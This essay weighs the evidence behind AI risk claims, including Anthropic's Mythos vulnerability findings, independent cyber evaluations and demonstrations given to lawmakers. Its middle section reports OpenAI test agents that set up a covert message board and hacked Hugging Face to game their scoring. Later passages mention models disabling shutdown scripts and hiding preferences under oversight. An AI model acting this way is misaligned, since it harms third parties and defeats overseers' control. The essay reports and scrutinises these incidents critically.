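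Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) presented evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. They admitted that the FFmpeg flaw was not critical and would be hard to exploit. They also reported that the OpenBSD search took a thousand runs and cost almost $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost under $50. Citing only that figure would have been more impressive, but they warned that it makes sense only in hindsight.

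The most informative result Carlini and colleagues reported compared how well two models could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. In Anthropic's earlier test, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. Carlini and colleagues also wrote that engineers with no formal security training had asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and woken up to a complete, working attack. This implies that the model greatly increases what such engineers can do, but the evidence is an anecdote with no comparison group.

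Readers had to take most of the rest on trust. More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes of some of its reports. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and changing a single letter produces a different string. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can check that it matches the hash from April.

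This method proves that Anthropic had written the report by then, but not that the flaw was serious. A company could also publish a thousand hashes and later reveal only the reports that turned out well. Anthropic's public ledger, launched in May, makes that harder because withdrawn entries stay on the list, marked as withdrawn.

The claim about thousands of serious flaws was partly an extrapolation. Professional contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89%. Carlini and colleagues said that if that rate held for the remaining reports, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

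### Bankers and sceptics

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). They wanted to make sure banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television and said the bankers were already in town.

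The officials had probably heard about the model privately rather than from the press, since they met the bankers on the day the coverage began and Anthropic said it had been discussing the model with the US government. The meeting is good evidence that they took the warning seriously, but weaker evidence that the warning was right, because a treasury secretary who hears of a possible threat to the banks has reason to pass it on before anyone has checked it.

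Some technical readers also thought Anthropic had acted reasonably, including the programmer Simon Willison, who wrote *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, said Anthropic had given no false-positive rate and no comparison with existing automated tools. AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin* quotes her as saying that withholding the model also "obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims". Henry Ajder, another expert in the article, disagreed with the charge of theatre and found Anthropic's claims "substantial".

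The security specialist Bruce Schneier likewise complained of a "highlight reel". His *Mythos and Cybersecurity* pointed out that other AI systems that catch nearly every real flaw also report convincing flaws in code that has none. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected to Anthropic's reliance on the 198 reviews. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, noted that the model's 244-page system card contained no count of zero-days.

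Gary Marcus thought Mythos was less of an advance than people believed. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, published the day after the announcement, he argued that Anthropic had made the test easier than a real attack by turning off a browser defence, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its predecessors. He felt that "we were played", but he also called the result a proof of concept that should prompt governments to prepare.

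Sam Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, dismissed the announcement as "fear-based marketing". Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims about their own models.

### How many of the flaws were real

Carlini and colleagues had reported no false positives so far in FFmpeg, where a separate testing tool can confirm each error, but critics wanted to know about the model's findings in other software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May covered 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical and that people, mostly at outside security firms, had since checked. These reviewers judged 90.6% to be real and agreed that 1,094 were high or critical, which is 62.4% of those checked, or 69% of the real ones.

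By 2 November the firms had checked 6,376 findings of all severities and judged 94.2% of them real, as Anthropic (2026) reported on its disclosure dashboard. That percentage is flattering in a few ways:

- It includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the developers don't intend to fix.
- The firms had checked only 17% of the 37,966 findings, and Anthropic had sent them the most serious ones first.
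- In the procedure that Carlini and colleagues described, a second copy of the model reviewed each report before any person saw it. The figure therefore doesn't answer Schneier's question about the model's unfiltered output.

Anthropic's severity ratings look worse than its false-positive rate. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares the ratings for findings assessed by both Claude and the software's maintainers, the people, often volunteers, who look after a piece of open-source software. Claude rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Maintainers may sometimes underrate flaws in their own work, but a gap that wide suggests that Claude's ratings were too high.

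The most awkward case for Anthropic is curl, a data-transfer program that many people have checked for flaws. Mythos reported five "confirmed" security flaws in it. After hours of checking, curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, concluded that one was a low-severity vulnerability, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced free scans for projects that asked for them. A later batch of reports on curl was no better. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities and 6 were minor, with 9 still to assess. Curl was an unusually hard test because other AI tools had searched it before Mythos did.

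Khlaaf's criticism of what Anthropic published in April was fair. The later figures don't support the suspicion that most of the findings were imaginary, at least among those that people checked, but they do suggest that readers should have discounted "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" by perhaps a third to a half.

### Whether other models could do the same

Marcus's point about smaller models drew on tests by AISLE, a security startup, which said that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented. Marcus acknowledged that they did so "in a simplified preparation". This caveat matters because recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole program.

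Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, the small blocks of code that make it up, and 5 of them contain a serious flaw. A small model that flags 80% of flawed functions and 10% of sound ones will look impressive when someone hands it a flawed function. If it searches the whole program, it will flag 4 flawed functions and about 1,000 sound ones, and somebody will have to check them all.

In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished between finding a flaw and building an attack that uses it, two abilities that were often confused in the debate. Combining about fifteen tests, mostly of building attacks, it estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in AI models since early 2025 (with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months) and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.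 Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because testers had used an early version of Mythos or tests on which both models got nearly perfect scores.

Epoch AI found it harder to judge whether Mythos was much better than older models at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just given companies up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. So Marcus was partly right about finding flaws, though mostly wrong about building attacks.

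The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to sell, had tested the model itself. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, gives the model a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Mythos Preview took over the network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

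The institute warned that its test network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. Marcus had correctly made a similar objection to Anthropic's tests. In its first tests, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, which included industrial equipment. In a later test, the version that Anthropic's partners were using completed this simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

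By December, the "weakly defended" qualification applied less well to the newest models. The institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models took over a hardened network in every completed run. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. But the network had no active defenders, the models ran without safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. These results don't prove that Mythos could have done the same in April, but they support Anthropic's forecast that other companies would soon have models at least as capable.

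Mythos Preview also produced a result that outsiders could check. Anthropic reported on 28 July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that the model and one researcher had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000. The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength, which cryptographers usually measure in bits. Each bit doubles the work of breaking a key, so halving the number of bits cuts that work by far more than half.

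HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. They had good reason to defend their work, so their withdrawal is more convincing than anything further Anthropic could say. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no one's data at risk. The attack is also a mathematical result, so it provides little evidence of how well the model breaks into networks.

### The June release

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released two models of the same class, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the website mythos.one, Fable 5 passes high-risk requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 lifts those safeguards in some areas for trusted partners. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5 did modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks.

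Marcus thought the release proved him right. He said the world had not ended, Anthropic's valuation had risen sharply, and the company had now "tacked some guardrails on" and put the supposedly dangerous model on sale. But Anthropic had written in April that it eventually wanted to offer such models widely once it had better safeguards, and that it would first try those safeguards on a less dangerous model, so the release didn't break a promise.

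The timing is harder to defend. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It released two such models 18 days later. Its engineers may have finished the safeguards in that time, or the safeguards may have been nearly finished when Anthropic wrote the statement. Outsiders could have told whether Anthropic had made progress on safety or was commercially impatient only by testing the safeguards, which most of Marcus's readers couldn't do.

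Because the delay was short, people can also infer less from Anthropic's decision to withhold the model. Anthropic lost nine weeks of public sales, but large companies were ready to pay for access during that time, so the delay cost it much less than the phrase "too dangerous to release" implies.

Altman's charge of marketing was about Anthropic's motives, which none of these tests can measure. The announcement did bring the company attention, and Marcus may be right that it made investors keener. But the warning was accurate about building attacks, and Altman's company, OpenAI, later made much the same kind of claim about its own products. It gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra its "Critical" rating for cyber risk, and the AI Security Institute said its December results supported that rating.

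### Found, reported and fixed

Anthropic justified Project Glasswing as a way to get flaws fixed, so the number of flaws fixed is a better measure of its success than the number found. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and noted that almost none of the flaws had been patched. He also said it was untrue that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected to the press repeating the claim.

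The criticism became sharper in November. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported a count by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Anthropic's ledger included 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, which VulnCheck called "a staggering failure".

Anthropic's dashboard for the same date gives a different number of repairs:

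| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Repaired, by Anthropic's count | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 |

*Glasswing* (Cornelißen 2026) explains the difference between the counts of 629 and 217. Anthropic's 629 includes every reported flaw for which the maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they answered the report, while the 217 includes only flaws marked "fixed" in the ledger. VulnCheck emphasized that the ledger gained just 15 fixes between early September and November, but Anthropic's broader count rose from 421 to 629 over the same period. Anthropic presumably knew about many repairs that it hadn't yet entered as "fixed", and Garrity had already complained that its records didn't agree with each other.

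Even by the more generous count, maintainers had repaired only about one in eight of the reported flaws. Some reports were recent, and Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. But several maintainers had told the company they were overwhelmed, and some had asked it to slow down. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, in some cases at the maintainers' request. Curl's maintainers now want people to report lesser flaws in public because of what they call an "avalanche" of reports.

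Both counts leave out the flaws that Glasswing's partners repaired in their own software. Mozilla, for instance, fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. A company can repair its own code without waiting for a volunteer, so partners probably repaired a larger share of what they found. Outsiders can't check most of this work, and VulnCheck's count can't show whether the project as a whole succeeded.

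### Whether the predicted harm arrived

The independent tests and the HAWK attack show that the capability was real, but not whether it led to serious harm. Anthropic had warned that the consequences could be severe if such models spread to people who would misuse them. By June, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and Anthropic had released Mythos 5, and sceptics pointed out that no cyber catastrophe had followed.

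VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly recorded flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. It concluded that the evidence didn't support the "danger narrative". But Anthropic had reported these flaws privately so that maintainers could fix them before attackers learned about them, so it would hope for a low number. An attacker with a similar model would look for other flaws and would not credit them to Anthropic.

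Several things may explain why no catastrophe occurred. Attackers may still find it easier to trick an employee into giving up a password than to build a new attack. Safeguards may have stopped some attackers. The warning may also have helped, since companies were fixing software faster. Anthropic reported in May that Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual.

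Anthropic's warning was mainly about people who might misuse a powerful model. But in the most serious AI hacking incident of the summer, a developer's own agents did the hacking without being asked to.

### The break-in

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit known software flaws. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face's systems.

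The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. The agents' messages and written reasoning suggest that they were still trying to get a passing score, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had misunderstood the scoring, and METR believes they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway, and at least one refused.

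Details of the break-in became public in stages. In July, OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had helped to compromise parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure (Shivam, 2026). It described the secret message board at a security conference on 5 August, and both OpenAI and METR published long reports on 26 August. The details made the event look larger than it had at first, whereas the log of GPT-4's CAPTCHA episode had made that feat look smaller.

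Journalists still simplified the incident. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) said the attack lasted six days. According to METR, the agents set up the main message board on 8 July, began the attack on 11 July and largely stopped on 12 July.

### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, refused payment for the work and was not trying to sell OpenAI's products. Two of its staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI, where they read the agents' messages and analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full private reasoning. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice and gave them more data after they complained of gaps.

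Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had also asked the investigators to look only at a particular period. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or OpenAI's plans for preventing another attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, although METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report said otherwise.

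METR disclosed pressures on its own judgement. It accepted about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI for the investigation, and it depends on good relations with AI companies. It wrote that it had been conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had affected its drafting and editing decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. There was also so much material that METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable".

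One commenter on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary.

The restrictions on METR give little reason to doubt that the attack happened. Its findings embarrassed OpenAI, and investigators trying to please the company would have had no reason to invent 700 attackers. The restrictions do make it harder to tell whether OpenAI had ignored earlier signs, because METR was not allowed to look into that.

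### What the accident added to the announcement

OpenAI and one of the investigators both called the break-in a "warning shot". The investigator, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, found it "absolutely wild" and feared it might be the last such warning. The phrase is generous to OpenAI, because a warning shot is fired on purpose to protect others from something worse, and OpenAI had lost control of its own test.

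The break-in could also serve as publicity, since it showed that OpenAI's agents could organise a large attack. But it would have been a reckless way to get publicity, because the attack had a real victim that could contradict OpenAI's account, and it exposed OpenAI to legal action. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. No court has yet ruled on the allegation. Publicity is a more plausible motive for some of what came afterwards, such as the choice of the phrase "warning shot" and the emphasis on having invited outsiders in.

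The lawsuit makes OpenAI's admissions more credible because it shows that making them carried legal risk. It may also make the next company slower to admit anything. METR worried that even its own criticism could have this effect, and companies have more to fear from a state lawsuit than from a nonprofit's report.

The break-in weakened some objections to the Mythos announcement much more than others. Marcus had complained that Anthropic's test was easier than real life, and in July AI agents broke into a real company's systems. For sceptics who refused to believe anything an AI company said about its own model, there was now a named victim and 1,300 transcripts that outsiders had read. But the agents were OpenAI's, and newer than Mythos Preview, so the attack couldn't show that Anthropic had described its model accurately in April. It also wouldn't persuade a sceptic who believed that safeguards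 would stop criminals from using these models, because no criminal was involved.

It is harder to find out whether the attack changed anyone's mind. The investigator who was so surprised was already studying AI risk. California's decision to sue isn't evidence of a changed mind either, because its lawyers may have been worried since April but had nothing to sue over until there was a victim. The national polls didn't survey the same people before and after the break-in. A better test would be to ask people who had publicly dismissed the Mythos announcement what they made of the break-in, preferably before they had read what their allies thought.

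On 29 September, eleven weeks after the attack, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. This might seem to provide the missing evidence, because outside audits are an obvious response to a test that went wrong inside a company.

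The order of events doesn't prove that the break-in led to the agreement. Between April and September, officials had also warned the banks about Mythos, an Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned, and Dario Amodei had called for a joint slowdown. Companies may also have wanted a voluntary agreement instead of a law. Drafts of the agreement would help show whether the break-in mattered. If a June draft already included the commitment to outside audits, the break-in did not inspire it. If the commitment first appeared in an August memo that discussed Hugging Face, that would be strong evidence that the break-in had an effect.

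### Doubts among the staff

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

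This warning resembles the April announcement, except that it came from staff and not from the company's launch material. Employees who own shares stand to lose money if their company can't sell its best model, so the warning goes against their interest to some extent. But outsiders can't check it any better than they could in April, and a report that "many" employees are worried leaves open how many are not.

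OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Its staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The July attack supports Anthropic's point about internal models, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on an internal OpenAI model and all of them were part of a test inside the company.

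## Private demonstrations for lawmakers and officials

Nonprofits and universities have shown officials dangerous AI capabilities in private, on laptops where the officials can watch or use the software themselves. Most of these presenters don't sell AI models, so officials have less reason to suspect advertising than when a company announces a dangerous model to customers and investors as well as the government. But few people outside the room can check what the officials saw.

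### The presenters

Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes a presentation that CivAI's founders, software engineers Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara, gave to legislative staff in Sacramento in May 2025. Their software used public information, such as LinkedIn profiles, to produce phishing emails, compromising fake images and scandalous news stories about particular people. Josh Lowenthal, a member of the California Assembly, let the founders clone his face and voice and called the results "strikingly accurate".

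CivAI also has a biological demonstration, which Hansen showed to a reporter in late 2025. TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*, published in January 2026, reports that his app got two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to give what looked like step-by-step instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax. The founders had already shown the demonstration privately about two dozen times, to lawmakers' offices, congressional committees and national security officials.

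The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, held a larger event in a House office building on 24 February 2025. The group's *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025) reports that teams from 14 universities took part, and that Representative Bill Foster and many congressional staff tried tools that designed new viruses and faked people's voices. One team, from the MIT student group MAIA, showed software that looked up businesses online, phoned them in a synthetic voice and kept them talking. MAIA's *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI, Feb 2025* (2025) warns that such calls could overwhelm emergency lines or flood congressional offices with fake constituents.

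NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, ran the closed session for House members in April 2026. The Department of Homeland Security funds the centre under a ten-year agreement. NCITE (2026) reported that its students and members of Congress used laptops to ask models without safeguards about attacks and explosives. The presenters used both American and foreign models and concealed the models' names. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and said it answered in under three seconds.

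These presenters have their own interests. Nonprofits need donors, and a counterterrorism centre can more easily justify its budget when terrorists have a new tool. Some presenters also work with AI companies. Rocco Casagrande, who took the test tubes to the White House, told a Senate forum in 2023 that his firm had been helping AI developers reduce biological risks since February of that year (Casagrande, 2023, *Written Statement*). Even so, most presenters would gain much less than Anthropic or OpenAI if an official concluded that a particular model was powerful.

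### Live, interactive and without a policy request

Pedro Allende, the Homeland Security under secretary for science and technology, said that typing in an attack plan and seeing the answer was "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson". His department funds NCITE, so he is not a neutral judge, but there is a good argument for letting lawmakers type their own questions. The presenter can't pick the answer in advance, whereas a film may show the worst of 20 runs. The presenter still chooses the models and the subjects, but has much less room to exaggerate.

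A live answer can also impress people more than it should. When NCITE returned to the Capitol on 1 September, a congressional aide got a plan for a terrorist attack from a chatbot and then asked, "Should I do this?" (NCITE, 2026). The chatbot told him that he should, and he called it "a real wake-up call". But the presenters had chosen a model that refuses nothing, so its agreement added little to what they had already told him. A chatbot that encourages a wavering attacker could be dangerous, but researchers would have to ask it many times and in many ways to find out how often it does so.

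CivAI's founders don't ask lawmakers for particular policies. Hiregowdara told Pluribus News that he wanted whatever lawmakers did to reflect the present state of the technology and not "some outdated impression of it". Staff who hear from lobbyists all week may find this refreshing, and it removes one reason to suspect exaggeration. But officials may hear nothing about a remedy, and fear appeals tend to work less well when they don't describe an effective response that the audience can carry out. This may matter less for legislators because they can ask experts for remedies, which most people in the fear-appeal experiments couldn't do.

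The MIT students proposed policies alongside their exhibits. For the exhibit on fake phone calls, they proposed watermarks for synthetic voices, which is a fairly natural response. For a second exhibit, about a model hiding its preferences when it detected human oversight, they proposed requiring AI companies to demonstrate safety before developing a system, and they rejected the idea that the United States must win an AI race. Someone could believe everything in that exhibit and disagree with both positions, and an official who disliked them might become more sceptical of the exhibit too.

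CivAI may not seem neutral to an aide who looks it up before a meeting. The media appearances listed on its *Press* page include an August 2026 opinion article in the Wall Street Journal calling for policies on powerful open-weight models, and a comment to NBC News that the country needs an independent regulator. These will give the aide a good idea of what the group wants, even if nobody asks for it in the meeting.

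The group has made some of its demonstrations public, including a tool released in 2024 that let people make a deepfake of themselves in five seconds. It keeps the biological app private, which is sensible if the app's instructions would work.

### How Palisade chooses what to show

Palisade, a nonprofit that makes demonstrations of AI risks for policymakers, mostly shows AI systems escaping human control and pays less attention to criminals misusing them. One of its staff, giving a personal view in an online discussion, said Palisade looks for results that current models can produce and that bear on a step in its account of how AI could take over. The results must also be understandable and "emotionally impactful" to non-experts, and they must pass the "onion test", an informal honesty standard under which people who learn more about the work should not feel that their first impression was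 misleading.

The staff member said that many results would look scary but that this was "almost incidental". In this account, emotion is only a sign that a result has changed how someone thinks about something important. The staff member also said that Palisade would publish a finding that hurt its own case. A critic in the discussion went through the group's work from before 2025, found mostly frightening stories about AI, and suggested that a team requiring emotional impact will keep experimenting until something looks scary. The staff member largely accepted this description of the early work, saying that Palisade seemed to have begun partly as a maker of "scary demos" and had since moved away from them.

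One of Palisade's briefing exercises supports that reply. The presenters give a group a simple cipher, let them think for a minute or two, and then show them an AI model trying out hypotheses and solving it. Most people are more astonished than frightened, though some are unmoved. Afterwards they stop objecting that AI can't be creative. An earlier version with a graduate-level maths problem failed because nobody could follow it. The staff member suspected that many participants would still say AI can't be creative if asked directly, so the exercise may stop people from raising the objection without changing what they believe.

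The critic is still right to worry about how Palisade Research finds its demonstrations. It gets ideas partly by presenting its argument to people, noting where they become sceptical, and looking for a real case of that step. This is a good way to answer doubts, but it is also a search for confirming examples. If a team tries ten ideas and briefs Congress on the one that worked, Congress needs to hear about the other nine too. Palisade acknowledged in a fundraising appeal that such research mostly produces "existence proofs", which show that a model can behave in some way under certain conditions but reveal less about when or why it does.

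### Evidence that the demonstrations changed anything

Most of the evidence is testimony from people who gave or attended a demonstration. Lowenthal called CivAI's presentation "a wake-up call for policymakers". Sam Hunter, who led NCITE's April session, said he had not had a more impactful experience in 20 years. Representative Don Bacon, who hadn't known about models without safeguards before the September event, enjoyed talking to the students from his district. Guests rarely criticize their hosts to reporters, and none of these remarks shows what anyone did afterward.

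What people did afterwards is better evidence. Michael Moore, the chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, demonstrated CivAI's software himself to election officials from the state's 15 counties and to the offices of three or four other secretaries of state. He evidently thought the demonstration was worth repeating. Election officials can also act on what they learn, for instance by phoning a colleague back before following an unusual instruction.

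NCITE's April demonstration also had a real effect, because it led to a return visit. NCITE says lawmakers on the 33-member committee were so shocked and impressed that they asked it to come back and present to all of Congress. The audience may have grown less than this suggests, because the April session was already open to all House members, according to a Politico report that the House Committee on Homeland Security reprinted. The committee may also have liked the session because it fit an existing concern about foreign adversaries. The committee called the event bipartisan but introduced the report with a line about House Republicans seeing "inside the adversary's playbook", and all the members Politico quoted were Republicans.

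The clearest sign of influence in a hearing involves Palisade. Representative Scott Perry named the group in a House hearing and said that AI had sometimes pursued its own goals over those of the people who wrote the code. He was presumably referring to Palisade's experiments in which models disabled a shutdown script, sometimes despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. But these experiments were public and had been covered in newspapers and on television. Palisade's appeal mentions Perry's remark as an effect of the research and does not credit a private briefing.

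No participant appears to have credited a private demonstration with a bill or a changed vote. Two days after its exhibition, the Center for AI Policy was "confident" that the event would help motivate Congress to legislate, but this was only a prediction. According to CivAI's list of press coverage, a California lawmaker cited its deepfake demonstration in a New York Times article about deepfake laws, but that doesn't show that the demonstration inspired one. In mid-September 2026, two weeks after NCITE's second visit, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards.

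A bill came much faster after an accident. Days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let officials order companies to shut down models that endangered lives or the economy. They may have been working on the idea already, but they could point to an event their colleagues had heard about.

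The House committee continued to work on AI. In April its chairman helped launch an investigation into the security risks of Chinese models, and in June witnesses at a hearing warned that AI had made sophisticated cyberattacks easier, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026). It is hard to credit NCITE with either, because OpenAI and Anthropic also privately briefed the committee in the week of the April session, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026), and Mythos had already been in the news for two weeks.

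Anthropic also gave the committee a live demonstration of Mythos in May. An aide told GovExec that the demonstration had reinforced the urgency of giving federal agencies access to the most advanced American models (*House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, 2026). That conclusion may well be right, since defenders need good tools, but a company selling such a model would also want the committee to reach it.

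TIME reported perhaps the best case of a changed belief. Hiregowdara said that senior staff at a congressional office were shocked by the biological demonstration because a major AI company's lobbyists had told them two weeks earlier that guardrails prevented such behaviour. One success is enough to disprove a claim like that, and the staff didn't need to know any biology to see that the models had answered. However, the account comes from the presenter, and the lobbyists may have been talking about newer models, which resist such requests better than the two in the app.

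CivAI could have learned more from its two dozen showings by randomly choosing which offices saw the app first. If the early offices had then asked companies harder questions or sought more technical advice than the offices still waiting, the demonstration would probably have been the reason. Even with so few showings, this comparison would have been better evidence than viewers' immediate reactions.

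### What outsiders cannot check

Lowenthal was well placed to judge a copy of his own voice, but hardly anyone in a congressional office can judge instructions for making a virus. TIME's reporter admitted that he couldn't either. A Google spokesperson said the company could not verify the results because it was unable to review the research, and that an expert in such weapons needed to assess them. Google had an obvious interest in casting doubt on the demonstration, but it was right that an expert was needed. Anthropic's own trials had found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell short of the company's threshold for danger.

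Hiregowdara said that independent biologists and virologists had reviewed the output and found the steps "by and large correct". The review suggests that CivAI was careful, but it doesn't establish that the instructions would work. If a procedure has 40 steps and each has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 40 are right is only about 45%. An expert would probably notice and fix a mistake, but the beginners people worry about might not. Hiregowdara also said that the models supply practical laboratory tips, which sceptics expect beginners to lack. The trial by Hong and colleagues showed that it is hard to tell from reading the output whether such tips are enough.

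NCITE's researchers asked a model with safeguards and one without them to plan an attack on the celebrations of America's 250th anniversary. The model with safeguards refused, and the other gave step-by-step instructions. This is good evidence that safeguards make a difference, but it doesn't measure uplift, which would take a comparison with a search engine. Garbarino's kidnapping question doesn't measure uplift either, since members of Congress advertise many of their public appearances.

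Concealing the models' names kept the session from showing extremists which ones to use. NCITE says that people can download more than 5,000 models of the most permissive kind for free and run them without anyone seeing what they ask. But a congressman who doesn't know which model he used can't ask its developer for an explanation or have another laboratory repeat the test.

People also garble private events when they describe them later. In June, Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) relayed Garbarino's interview with Punchbowl News. The kidnapping plan now took 30 seconds, and Raw Story attributed it to Anthropic's demonstration of Mythos, although Punchbowl had mentioned only an "unspecified model". The plan was probably the answer he had described in April. Garbarino also said that Anthropic had told Mythos to find a weakness in a bank and empty the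 accounts, and that it "went and did it". The bank was surely a simulation, but readers of the article couldn't have known that. He added that about 95% of his colleagues didn't understand what was going on, although all of them could have attended a session two months earlier.

Accounts of the White House test tubes disagree on which chatbot was used. The chemistry blogger Chemjobber (2024) quotes Bloomberg as saying that Claude suggested the pathogen, that Anthropic left Casagrande free to brief the government, and that the MIT geneticist Kevin Esvelt bought the synthetic DNA. Dance writes in the New York Times article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* (2026) that Esvelt asked ChatGPT. Casagrande and Esvelt may have used both, but an official who wanted to know which company had a problem would get a different answer from each outlet.

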